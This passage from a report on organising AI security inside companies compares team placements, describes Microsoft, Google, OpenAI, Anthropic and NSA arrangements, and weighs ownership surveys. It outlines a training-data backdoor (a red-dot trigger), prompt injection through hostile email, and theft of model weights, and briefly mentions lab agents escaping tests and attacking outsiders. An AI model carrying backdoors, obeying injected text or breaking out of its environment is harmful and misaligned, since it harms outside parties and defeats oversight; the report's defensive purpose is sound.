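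That is a good argument for a named owner, but one manager with protected time may be enough. A team makes sense only if the company has enough risky systems to keep it busy. Schulhoff himself would add no defences to a chatbot that only answers questions, as long as it can't take actions that affect others or access their data. Van der Veer is more worried about chatbots that deal with customers, because he knows of cases in which people manipulated them into legally binding deals. But a company whose only AI system answers questions about opening hours doesn't need an AI security team.

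### Specialists inside product teams

A specialist who works with the builders sees the design before it is finished and can help change it. For example, the specialist working on the support assistant could object to giving it access to every customer record while that access is still being planned. Van der Veer favours teaching security to AI engineers over expecting typical security professionals to master the mathematics, because those professionals risk becoming "a jack of all trades and master of none".

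Givre objects to letting builders test their own systems, because their success depends on how well the product works, while a tester succeeds by making it fail. He also thinks AI teams tend to test the wrong thing. They check whether the model produces harmful content, but may not check whether a document in the retrieval store can make an agent send data to a stranger.

The company can deal with the conflict by separating the roles. In the Escape interview, van der Veer recommends having different people prepare the training data and train the model, so that each group can catch the other's mistakes or sabotage. Similarly, a specialist can help design the assistant while someone outside the product team attacks it.

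Cost is a harder problem. A company with ten AI products would need ten specialists or have to leave some products without one. Each specialist would work largely alone, so lessons from one product might never reach the others. This placement suits a company with one or two products that carry most of its risk.

### A function outside the security programme

Companies that train models can apply some defences only during training. Van der Veer illustrates this with a model that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An attacker adds pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot to the training data and labels them as enemies. The finished model passes its tests because no aircraft in the test set has a red dot. Later, the attacker can shine a laser dot on a commercial aircraft and the model will classify it as an enemy. A security engineer can't find the fault by reviewing code, because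 it came from the training data.

Possible countermeasures include looking for odd examples in the training data, adding noise to it, or using a smaller model that has less room to memorise such details. None is certain to work, and some make the model less accurate. People close to the training process can best judge that trade-off. A CISO's team that sees only the finished model can restrict what the model controls but can't retrain it. This argument is weak for a deployer that rents a model, because the deployer does none of the training.

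A team outside security can also handle AI failures that don't involve an attacker. Microsoft treats bad medical advice from an AI system, or an unwise promise by one that binds the company, as a product malfunction. A team responsible for all AI failures can start work on a leaked record before anyone knows whether an attack caused the leak.

Banks are the nearest example. Venables says they have model validation teams, set up for earlier kinds of algorithm, that can also test generative models. These teams work alongside security, compliance and legal staff, so AI security in a bank "doesn't live in one place". He thinks banks do this well but says few other companies have anything comparable. His account suggests that an outside team can work as one check among several, but it does not support leaving security to the AI department alone.

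AI security testers have the most serious conflict of interest when they report to the person responsible for releasing models. Suppose they find, a week before launch, that an attack works twice in a hundred tries. A head of AI whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to call that acceptable. The company could have the testers report to a chief risk officer or the board instead, though they might then hear about new models later. Moving them under the CISO doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because some CISOs report to the executive who wants the launch.

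The other difficulty is that an outside function adds an organisational boundary that attacks can cross. In an attack like EchoLeak, the AI department might hold the prompts while the SOC held the mail and browser records, and neither could reconstruct the attack alone. Some boards are already pushing the other way, towards a wider role for the CISO. Venables has seen CISOs present their AI security work and then face questions about safety, bias and privacy. Some accept the wider role and others resist it. If the CISO accepts, there is less need for a separate AI risk function, but the security programme becomes responsible for subjects, such as discrimination law, that its staff may know little about.

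### What product security and cloud security suggest

Product security was also once a new specialism. The Berryville Institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on buffer overflows and on attacking finished programs. Practitioners later began to analyse source code and the design of whole systems. In 2009, McGraw and colleagues, with help from Venables, created the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records what leading companies' software security teams do.

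In BSIMM, a central "software security group" leads product security, while developers across the company carry out much of the work. McGraw asked Venables whether companies now have an equivalent group for AI. Venables first listed industry bodies that write standards and, when McGraw pressed him, described the spread of teams in banks. He thinks the field is close to being ready for an AI version of BSIMM. Such a study would describe how admired companies organise the work, but it couldn't establish that a central group makes software safer.

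Companies that rent an AI model now share responsibility for security with the provider, much as cloud customers do. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and by 2009 a new industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, had published its first guidance. Customers had to learn that the provider protected the data centres while they remained responsible for their own accounts, settings and data.

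Specialists could turn much of what they knew about the cloud into automatic checks. For example, whether a storage folder is open to the public is a yes-or-no question, so a tool can test for it on every account each night. Once an expert has written the check, someone with much less training can act on the result.

Existing security teams can take over agent permissions fairly soon, because a tool could check them. For example, it could list every agent that reads email from outsiders and can also send data out. The model's behaviour is harder to check, because a test for prompt injection gives a rate instead of a yes or no, and no one has found a nightly settings check that would replace such a test. Adaptive testing will therefore probably stay with specialists for longer.

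The pace is also different. BSIMM was created eleven years after the Berryville Institute's starting point of 1998. A company that waits that long for settled practice will have replaced its models many times. Venables compares the present with the early internet, when companies had web servers, firewalls and databases but hadn't worked out how to arrange them safely. He expects most of the trouble to come again from how the parts are arranged, this time agents, their stored memories and the documents they retrieve.

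### A small expert team, with existing teams running the controls

A mixed arrangement is probably best for a deployer with several agents, and it is compatible with most of these arguments. A few experts inside the security programme choose the methods and take the hard cases, while existing teams run the controls. Schulhoff's researcher on the security team would fit this arrangement, as would van der Veer's division of labour, in which AI engineers protect the model, application security staff and suppliers handle conventional controls, and others handle governance.

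For the support assistant, the experts would work out how an attacker might misuse it through a hostile email, then attack it themselves before launch. The identity team would create the assistant's account and restrict its permissions. Product security engineers would review the surrounding code. The SOC would watch the logs, using alerts the experts helped write, and call the experts when it couldn't interpret what the model had done.

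OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Center of Excellence Guide* proposes a broader group that brings together security, legal, data science and operations staff and the people who use the systems. OWASP (2024) presents this as a way to improve companies' existing centres of excellence. Such a group can agree on policy and spread good practice, but companies still need people on call because a committee drawn from five departments can't investigate a leak in the middle of the night.

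The mixed form depends on the experts having enough time. If a company has three experts who each work 45 weeks a year and spend half that time testing, they have about 67 weeks for tests. If a careful test takes one person three weeks, they can complete 22 a year. A company with 30 AI systems that changes the model in each of them twice a year would need 60 tests for those changes alone.

The experts would have to choose which systems to test themselves. They could keep those that read text from outsiders, have access to sensitive data and can send that data out, along with any that can do serious damage in other ways. Product security engineers could test the rest with scripts that the experts maintain. If the existing teams have no time for this and send everything back, systems will have to wait for the experts, and product managers with a launch date will look for ways to avoid the review.

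The experts also need some authority. If their findings are only advice, the manager of the support assistant can launch it without acting on them. A small firm with two security people may have too few staff to form an expert team, but one of the two can still be the named owner, limit permissions and hire an outside tester for any agent that reads email from strangers.

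## How have technology companies and AI laboratories organised it?

The large technology companies that have described their arrangements mostly use a version of the mixed form, in which AI specialists work alongside an existing security programme. AI laboratories divide the work further because they also have to protect their models and decide whether new ones are safe to release. Microsoft's accounts, published over several years, also show how the job has changed.

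### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that he founded the team in 2018, although CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019. The team began with security experts who attacked machine learning systems much as other red teams attacked other software. They tested the traditional concerns of confidentiality, integrity and availability by looking for ways to read a system's data, alter it or stop the system from working.

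Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers studying whether generative systems could harm people even without an attack. According to Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the two groups realised they would do better together and merged into one larger team. Its remit came to include harmful, biased or invented answers.

The team got access to GPT-4 before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, and found that the attacks it had developed against earlier systems no longer worked. Siva Kumar says it had to rethink its tools, its list of possible failures and its idea of who the attacker was. He once thought his job was to imitate hostile states, but his team now also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no special training found many of the best-known attacks.

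The staff changed to match. Ray mentions a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and the team's members speak 17 languages between them. By 2026 the team also included a psychologist and a specialist in biological weapons.

One of Microsoft's grading scales explains why a team of security engineers might need such colleagues. Yonatan Zunger, who proposed the Copilot permissions test, describes it in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Microsoft's Yonatan Zunger on Red Teaming Generative AI* (2024). The scale covers answers that could help someone do something dangerous, such as make a weapon:

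- At severity 0, the system refuses to help.
- At severities 1 and 2, it gives information that anyone could find online.
- At severity 3, it gives an answer that might help with one of the hard steps.
- At severity 4, that answer is correct.

Zunger can't tell a severity 3 answer from a severity 4 because he doesn't know how to make a biological weapon. At severity 3 or above, Microsoft may therefore ask a government to have someone with the right clearance check the answer. A tester who breaks into a database, by contrast, can confirm from the stolen records that the attack worked.

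Even Microsoft's enlarged team needs outside help. The company says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it worked over the past year with ten firms that test AI systems generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It has also started an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft says it does this because no single internal team can fully reproduce the expertise, languages and regional knowledge the work requires.

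Microsoft has kept its AI Red Team separate from its main red team. In 2024 Zunger described the AI team as specialists in what goes wrong "when you treat an AI system as an AI system", while traditional security testing covers the software around it. CSO Online reports that the two were still separate organisations in 2026 but worked increasingly closely. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, attributes the closer cooperation to agents, which combine ordinary software risks with newer AI risks. This fits the operation Bullwinkel and colleagues described, in which testers needed both prompt injection and a script to reach private data. If most products become agents, the case for separate red teams weakens.

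### Who the team answers to and who can stop a launch

Yonatan Zunger is both Deputy CISO and corporate vice president of AI Safety and Security at Microsoft, according to the company's *Yonatan Zunger posts*. Microsoft introduced deputy CISOs in 2024, when its CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, wanted specialist help in particular areas, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. GeekWire reported that year that the deputies answered directly to the CISO's office.

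Zunger defines his organisation's remit broadly: "If it involves AI, and someone or something can get hurt, it's in scope." The organisation evaluates products before release, builds shared tools, trains engineers and helps coordinate the response to AI incidents across the company. Microsoft therefore has a single team covering every kind of AI failure, and that team is still under the CISO. But this also makes the CISO answerable for subjects as different as stolen passwords and a chatbot's replies to people in distress.

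The AI Red Team was under Zunger in late 2024, but its reporting line has been less clear since. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* describes a later reorganisation in which "red teams" continued to report directly to Tsyganskiy, but it doesn't mention Zunger or say whether these include the AI Red Team. Either way, the team appears to be close to the CISO in the hierarchy, and Ray says it is separate from the people who build the products.

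Microsoft also has a responsible AI programme with its own chain of command. Its president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council of vice presidents from every part of the business. Below the council, "responsible AI champions" work inside the product groups. An Office of Responsible AI advises on sensitive uses, meaning those that could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights. The office dealt with more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

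The power to delay a launch is less clear. In 2023 Microsoft reported committing to independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment. That makes the test compulsory but leaves open who decides what to do if a system fails. Ray says the team passes its findings to a separate measurement team, which judges how serious the problem is, and then to other groups that deal with it. Zunger says the testers' reports are structured like those from an ordinary security test, except that sometimes nobody yet knows the fix. The product team then has to work one out with engineers and researchers, possibly with a launch date approaching.

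Microsoft's AI Red Team evidently tests only a small share of what the company releases. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 100 red team operations in the calendar year 2025, though the periods differ and one operation might cover several features. Zunger said in 2024 that automated measurement deals with threats Microsoft already understands, while the red team takes novel or high-risk systems. A deployer with three experts and 30 systems would need to ration its experts' time in the same way.

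### AI requirements in Microsoft's development process

Most of Microsoft's products therefore depend on their own engineers for security. Those engineers already follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security requirements and checks that runs from a product's design to its operation. The SDL reached its twentieth anniversary in March 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft enforces it through automated controls and human reviews.

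In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was adding AI requirements to this process. The announcement names six areas and gives only a line on each, but the support assistant from the opening case shows what they could involve:

- **Threat modelling:** the product team works out what a hostile email could make the assistant do.
- **Observability:** the assistant's logs show what it read and which tools it used.
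- **Memory protections:** one customer's details can't turn up in another customer's conversation, and an attacker can't plant false information for the assistant to remember.
- **Agent identity and access control:** the assistant has its own account, with permissions that match its role.
- **Model publishing:** the company has a set process for releasing and managing models.
- **Shutdown:** someone can stop the assistant safely when it misbehaves.

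Threat modelling, logging and access control were already part of ordinary security work, so Microsoft is mainly extending them here. Memory and model publishing are less familiar. Shutdown is familiar in principle, but stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave one record changed and another not.

An engineer building an assistant meets these requirements through the same process as the older ones, without needing to know about a separate AI security department. The specialists write the requirements and teach people how to meet them. Microsoft says it has added new threat modelling techniques for agents to both the SDL and its Responsible AI Standard, the company's rules for building and using AI, and that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the techniques.

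Microsoft describes AI threats as "fundamentally different" from older ones in the announcement, but it chose to handle them through its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which is more than 20 years old. It acknowledges that models, tools and agents change faster than its traditional reviews can follow, and that AI risks often start in business processes and interface design, which the SDL did not previously cover. The announcement gives no figures on whether products built under the new requirements have fewer flaws.

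### Google and Nvidia

Google gives other companies similar advice in its Secure AI Framework, published in June 2023. The first of its six elements is to expand existing security foundations to cover AI. Others include extending detection and response to AI, using the same controls across platforms, and judging an AI system's risks in the context of the business process it serves. A company that followed this advice would send alerts from the support assistant to its SOC rather than set up a second monitoring team.

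Phil Venables, then CISO of Google Cloud, was one of the two executives who announced the framework, so his later support for building on existing controls isn't independent evidence for it. In the announcement, the executives suggested that organisations could adapt defences against SQL injection, such as cleaning the input, to help against prompt injection. David C of the NCSC has since warned against treating the two attacks as alike, so a company that follows Google's advice still needs someone who knows which existing controls don't work for AI.

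In July 2023 Google described an AI red team that works closely with its traditional red teams and adds people with the expertise to attack models. The attacks Google listed included prompt injection, poisoned training data and theft of the model. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has had its own vice president of security since May 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* identifies him as Flynn, a former CISO at Amazon and Uber. His appointment suggests that Google thought the laboratory needed its own senior security executive, even though the parent company has a large security programme.

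Nvidia, which makes the chips most laboratories use to train models, introduced its AI red team in 2023. The team was made up of offensive security professionals and data scientists, a narrower range of expertise than Microsoft's and one that an ordinary company could copy more easily. Its members can test a model and the software around it, but they would probably need help to judge a chatbot's effect on someone in distress.

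### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, split the work into at least four parts. Security staff protect the company's systems and models from intruders. Other staff look for and block customers who misuse the product, for example to write scam emails. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when no attacker is involved. A fourth group tests whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards are strong enough to release it. OpenAI calls this testing preparedness.

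The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different parts of the company reviews the evidence on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay a release until its concerns were addressed. On paper, this is a clearer power to delay than any in Microsoft's descriptions of its red team. The framework also links release to security, since a model with highly dangerous capabilities needs strong protection against theft as well as misuse.

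Anthropic's Safeguards team handles misuse. In August 2025 the company said the team was made up of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They help shape how a model is trained, test it before launch and watch for abuse afterwards. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release.

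Dividing the work this way lets each group hire the people it needs, but incidents don't always fit the division. If an agent under test broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, the security staff would see an intrusion, the alignment researchers would see a model pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted, and the people running the test would see a badly configured experiment. Both laboratories had incidents in 2026 in which their own agents attacked outsiders, and both paused some work afterwards.

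### Why model weights need their own protection

Security staff at an AI laboratory have to protect model weights, a duty that staff at most companies don't have. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a complete copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can't monitor the copy, block its users or take it back. A stolen password is much less serious in this respect because the company can change it.

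Microsoft says that weights need protection equivalent to source code. If anything, this understates the problem, because stolen weights are a finished product that works without the company's engineers or guardrails. Zunger describes two ways to steal a model. A thief can break into the machines that hold it and copy the files, or someone with ordinary access can ask it a very large number of questions and use the answers to reconstruct some of what it can do. He says Microsoft has seen people in one country probe another country's models in this second way, particularly where there are export restrictions. Preventing the first kind of theft requires very strong conventional security. The people who watch for misuse are more likely to notice the second, because it looks like heavy use by a customer.

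Model weights are stored in large files, which are slow to steal if the company limits outgoing traffic. The stricter security that Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, and a requirement that a second person approve access to them. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the SOC time to notice. The limit also hinders researchers who have good reasons to move large files, so security staff need enough authority to impose it.

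A deployer that rents its model doesn't hold the weights, so it can leave this duty to the supplier. If it downloads a model that anyone can get, the weights aren't secret. If it fine-tunes a model, though, Zunger's rule is to assume that anyone who can use that model can also extract the tuning data by questioning it repeatedly. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails should therefore restrict access to the model as strictly as access to the emails.

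### The NSA's AI Security Center

Governments have also created specialist units. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The AI centre helps protect AI in national security systems and the defence industry. It also publishes advice for others, including guidance with partner agencies on deploying AI systems securely (April 2024) and protecting AI data (May 2025).

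Like many companies, the NSA put a dedicated team inside an existing security organisation. However, the centre mostly advises people who run AI systems elsewhere, and a company can release a product without the centre's approval. It is a better model for a group that writes standards than for one that has to respond when an assistant leaks a record.

### How the cases fit the four placements

None of the companies relies on a single placement, so the table gives the closest match for each organisation.

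| Organisation | Closest placement | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Dedicated team close to the CISO, with a responsible AI programme outside security and champions in product groups | Central reviewers check products first, but it is unclear who has the final say |
| Google | Dedicated AI red team alongside the other red teams, with a separate head of security at DeepMind | Unclear |
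| Nvidia | Dedicated AI red team, reporting line unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Security programme, with separate functions for misuse, alignment and preparedness | Company leadership, and the board's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Security programme, with separate functions for misuse, alignment and capability testing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) |
| NSA | Dedicated unit inside the agency's cybersecurity organisation | Nobody, for companies that take its advice |

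The laboratories make the most use of functions outside the security programme. That fits the argument that only people close to training can apply some defences. A company that rents its model therefore has much less reason to copy the laboratories. Microsoft's development process is more useful to such a company because it depends on product engineers and existing reviews, and needs only a few specialists to maintain it.

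Every organisation in the table has a special owner for AI security, but this is weak evidence of how common such owners are, because companies seldom publish articles about teams they don't have. Nearly all the accounts come from the organisations themselves, and the press articles rely heavily on interviews with their staff. These sources are fairly reliable on which teams exist and what they are supposed to do, but much less informative about how often a team asked for a delay and whether it got one.

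## Who owns AI security in other organisations, and whom do they hire?

Most companies never publish who secures their AI systems, so surveys are the main evidence about them. Three surveys from the summer of 2025 put different questions to different people, so their figures could all be accurate even though they seem to conflict. In one, security teams took the lead in 53% of organisations. In another, the CISO had primary responsibility in 14.5%. In the third, 96% of CISOs said they were responsible for AI governance and risk.

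### Who is responsible, according to four surveys

The 53% comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a press release about an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The release reports that security teams are "taking the lead in AI protection" but doesn't quote the question. A team can take the lead while others share the work, and Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* (2025) describes ownership of AI among the same respondents as diffuse.

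Hillary Baron, who leads research at the Alliance, told Techstrong TV that the respondents came mainly from the Alliance's own audience, who already take an interest in cloud security. About a fifth were executives. The respondents probably work in companies where the security department has more influence than usual.

The 14.5% comes from a survey by Acuvity, a company that sold AI security products. Acuvity AI (2025) announced the results that October, and the security company Proofpoint later reissued the report under its own name. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) gives the exact question, "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?", which allowed only one answer. About 275 senior people in security, IT, risk and compliance answered it in August and September 2025, all at US organisations with more than 500 employees:

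| Primary responsibility | Share |
|---|---|
| Chief information officer (CIO) or IT department | 29% |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% |
| CISO or security department | 14.5% |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% |
| Shared | 10.1% |

Proofpoint emphasises that the CISO came fourth, but in a random sample of 275, chance alone could change the order of the roles ranked second to fifth. The CIO's lead is too large to be explained by chance, but it may partly reflect company structure. Many CISOs report to the CIO, so someone whose security team is part of the IT department could reasonably have picked either answer.

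Proofpoint's summaries also need checking against its own charts. One headline figure is that 39% of organisations "lack any form of AI governance", but in the underlying chart only 3% have none. The other 36% have a defined framework or ad hoc practices.

The 96% comes from *The CISO Report* (2026) by Splunk, which sells software that SOCs use to search their logs. The research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs for the report in July and August 2025. Splunk concludes that CISOs have become "the de facto AI policy leaders at their organizations". The report also describes CISOs vetting proposed uses of AI on committees with other departments, and a CISO with one vote on such a committee could honestly claim some responsibility for AI risk.

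ISACA, the professional association for auditors and security staff, ran a larger and more recent poll. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 people who work in audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology. The European respondents answered between 6 and 22 February (ISACA, 2026). Asked who had ultimate responsibility for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO.

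Another 20% didn't know, which is worrying because finding out who is responsible is part of an auditor's job. More than half of the respondents (56%) also didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

### Why the answers conflict

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Google | Security team takes the lead in protecting AI | 53% |
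| Proofpoint, August to September 2025 | About 275 senior US staff | Acuvity | CISO or security department has primary responsibility for AI security | 14.5% |
| Splunk, July to August 2025 | 650 CISOs | Splunk | CISO is responsible for AI governance and risk management | 96% |
| ISACA, early 2026 | More than 3,400 audit, security and related staff | ISACA | CISO has ultimate responsibility for AI | 13% |

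The company with the support assistant could have contributed to all four results. Suppose its CIO chose the assistant and pays for its platform. A manager might well name the CIO when asked who has primary responsibility for the assistant's security. The CISO's staff test the assistant and watch its logs, so they take the lead in protecting it. The CISO also sits on the committee that approved the assistant, and the board answers to shareholders and regulators if the assistant causes harm. These answers are all true, but they leave it unclear who may switch the assistant off outside working hours.

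The survey results depend on who answers almost as much as on how the question is worded. A CISO has reasons to claim responsibility for AI risk, while a chief data officer may think of the same work as data management. The Alliance surveyed security enthusiasts, and Acuvity sought senior people, including CIOs and chief data officers.

The sponsors' interests probably affect the conclusions more than they affect the raw numbers. Proofpoint, which sells products for securing AI, infers from scattered ownership that companies need "entirely new approaches". Splunk's customers include the CISOs whose growing importance it describes. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials rather than security software, so it benefits when professionals feel unprepared. Its ownership result is still the most useful of the four for judging how much confusion there is, because it has the largest sample and reports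 how many respondents didn't know.

### Disputes over who should own it

HiddenLayer, which sells software for protecting AI models, surveyed 250 IT leaders and reported that 76% of organisations had an ongoing internal debate about which teams should control AI security (HiddenLayer, 2024). The press release must be from 2025 despite its date, since it gives breach figures for the whole of 2024. A year later, the company reported that 73% of organisations had internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls, based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders (HiddenLayer, 2026).

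The small fall doesn't show that companies are settling the matter, because with two samples of 250, a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be chance. The wording also changed from "debate" to "conflict", and neither release quotes the question. Managers could truthfully report a "debate" after a single calm discussion about who should test a chatbot.

There are other reasons for caution. In the earlier survey, 74% of organisations said they definitely knew they'd had an AI breach in 2024, a figure so high that the respondents were either unusual or using "breach" very loosely. The size of the later survey is also uncertain, because HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) describes research from more than 500 security professionals, twice the number in the press release. It's reasonable to conclude that arguments about ownership are common, but not to rely much on the exact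 percentages.

### How many have a dedicated team

Microsoft's white paper *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security* has the most detailed figures on teams. In it, 45% of respondents had a dedicated AI security team and another 35% planned one. Of these two groups, 64% said the team reported, or would report, to a security decision-maker, who could be the CISO or someone below the CISO.

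The figures are more than two years old. Microsoft surveyed 402 IT and data security decision-makers in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and other English-speaking markets in June 2024, and another 409 in the US in July 2024. Microsoft doesn't specify which survey produced the figures on teams. Neither survey included companies with fewer than 1,000 employees.

If existing teams reported to security as often as planned ones, about 29% of these companies (64% of 45%) already had a dedicated team inside the security programme. That would have made this arrangement common among large companies in 2024, but not the norm. It is unknown how many of the 35% later formed the team they planned.

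The median team size was surprisingly large at 24 people, though this includes the intended size of teams that didn't exist yet. Few companies could have found 24 AI security specialists in 2024. Microsoft also calls the teams "cross-functional" and recommends a committee with members from legal, compliance and risk management. Many of the 24 therefore probably had other full-time jobs and attended meetings. Some of these "dedicated teams" would then be closer to the centre of excellence that OWASP proposes than to a group that can investigate a leak.

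Respondents expected several departments to contribute to the budget for new AI security products, and named IT (63%) slightly more often than the security department (57%). This may help explain Proofpoint's result, since people often regard whoever pays for something as its owner.

Among Microsoft's respondents, 72% planned to buy a new product dedicated to AI security and 64% planned to use products they already had, so at least a third must have planned to do both. Microsoft, which sells security solutions, lists "form a dedicated security team" first in its advice and "adopt a comprehensive security solution" fourth.

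### Whether governance makes companies readier

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report, *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), calls AI governance "the strongest predictor of AI readiness". If governance caused readiness, a company would do well to write its policies before hiring anyone.

About 26% of the 300 organisations, or roughly 78, had comprehensive AI policies. Of these, 46% were early adopters of agents, compared with 25% of organisations with partial guidelines and 12% of those still developing a policy. The shares that had tried AI for security work were 70%, 43% and 39% respectively. The groups are small, but the gap between 46% and 12% is probably too wide to be due to chance.

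Good governance may not be what explains that gap. A large bank has lawyers to write policies and engineers to build agents, while a small manufacturer may have neither, so size and wealth could explain both the policies and the agents. The cause could also run the other way, with companies writing a comprehensive policy because they have started using agents and something has worried them. The same person also described the policy and rated the company's confidence, so someone who thinks well of their employer may have been favourable about both.

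Another problem is that the measures of readiness, which include agent use, staff training and confidence, don't count incidents or test whether attacks succeed. A company that adopts more agents gives attackers more targets, so it could score higher on readiness while becoming easier to break into.

Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud who worked on the survey, said on Techstrong TV that governance is "correlated" with success. But he also said that a company without it is almost certain to see its projects fail or end in disaster. One round of questionnaires can't establish the second claim. Following the same companies for several years, and comparing those of similar size and industry, would give stronger evidence.

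In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Naming an owner in a policy doesn't give that person the time or skill to do the work.

### What practitioners have said in interviews

Interviews cover far fewer people than surveys but show more clearly why the work doesn't get done. For *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, and his colleagues interviewed people who built machine learning systems and people who worked in security at 28 organisations. At 25 of them, the interviewees said they lacked the right tools to protect these systems and wanted guidance.

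Three years later, Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies weren't using the defences that researchers had developed. The paper's title, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"*, quotes one of them. Besides lacking knowledge, the interviewees couldn't judge how much risk their own models faced, and their employers gave them little reason to learn about attacks and rewarded them for other things. Training wouldn't change what employers reward. Someone has to have the job of asking for the defences, which supports the case for a named owner.

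OWASP, NIST and the large technology companies have now published guidance, and anyone can download Garak and try a set of attacks. Much of the earlier research concerned attacks that required some technical knowledge, such as altering an image so that a model would misclassify it. With newer systems, a stranger can attack a company's support assistant by sending it an email. That makes the threat easier to explain to a manager and harder to leave to the data scientists, because the damage happens in the company's mail and customer database.

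Many of the security operations centre (SOC) staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) acknowledged that they didn't understand what language models can do. One called the models "black boxes". Another asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" The European interviewees disagreed about whether any regulations applied to them.

These interviews were about using language models as tools in the SOC, so they are only indirect evidence about protecting other AI systems. Still, an analyst who can't follow the reasoning of a model that sorts alerts will probably also struggle to understand the logs of a support assistant that has leaked a record.

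### The jobs and the skills

Job titles in AI security aren't standard yet. The closest thing to an official US description is in the NICE framework, NIST's common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. Its 2025 version lists AI security as a "competency area", meaning knowledge and skills that people in several jobs might need, and doesn't define a separate work role for it. This fits the view that much of the work belongs to existing staff. NICE's definition is broader than most employers would want, since it covers securing AI against attack, containing it where an organisation uses it, and countering other people's malicious use of AI. A company hiring someone to protect its support assistant mainly needs the first two.

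An **AI security engineer** helps design and build the protection. For the support assistant, the engineer would make sure that ordinary code decides which customer records the assistant may open, keep access keys out of the model's reach, and specify what the logs must record. Most of this is software and identity engineering, but the engineer must also know how the software assembles the model's input and where text from outsiders can enter it. Someone from product security or cloud security perhaps already has most of these skills.

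An **AI red teamer** attacks the system. The job requires persistence in rewording attacks, enough programming to turn a successful injection into access to real data, and enough statistics to know that a few failed attempts prove little. It also requires clear writing, because a product team can't fix a weakness it doesn't understand. For most companies, a team with Nvidia's mix of skills is enough.

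An **AI security lead** decides which systems get attention. The lead keeps the inventory of AI systems, agrees with suppliers which logs the company will receive, argues with product managers about launch dates, and explains to executives what risk remains. The lead can know less than the engineer about how a model works, but must be able to tell a convincing test from a weak one.

Microsoft's white paper recommends a team with expertise in data science, cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning. Few people have all four, so a job advertisement that asks for them all will probably attract either nobody or people who exaggerate. A company that can afford two posts would do better to hire people with different skills, such as a product security engineer and a data scientist who enjoys finding ways to make systems fail. A company that can afford only one post should probably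 choose the security engineer and hire outside testers when needed, because permissions and ordinary code provide the most dependable protection.

There is little evidence about demand for these jobs. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents expected their organisation to add AI-related jobs in the next 12 months, up from 31% in 2025, but that figure covers all AI jobs. Of the CISOs Splunk surveyed, 47% called talent shortages a moderate or significant obstacle, compared with 89% for the pace of technological change. They also prioritised training their existing staff. For a company with one or two agents, training is likely to be quicker than recruiting, particularly if Givre is right that security staff can learn the basics without a background in machine learning.

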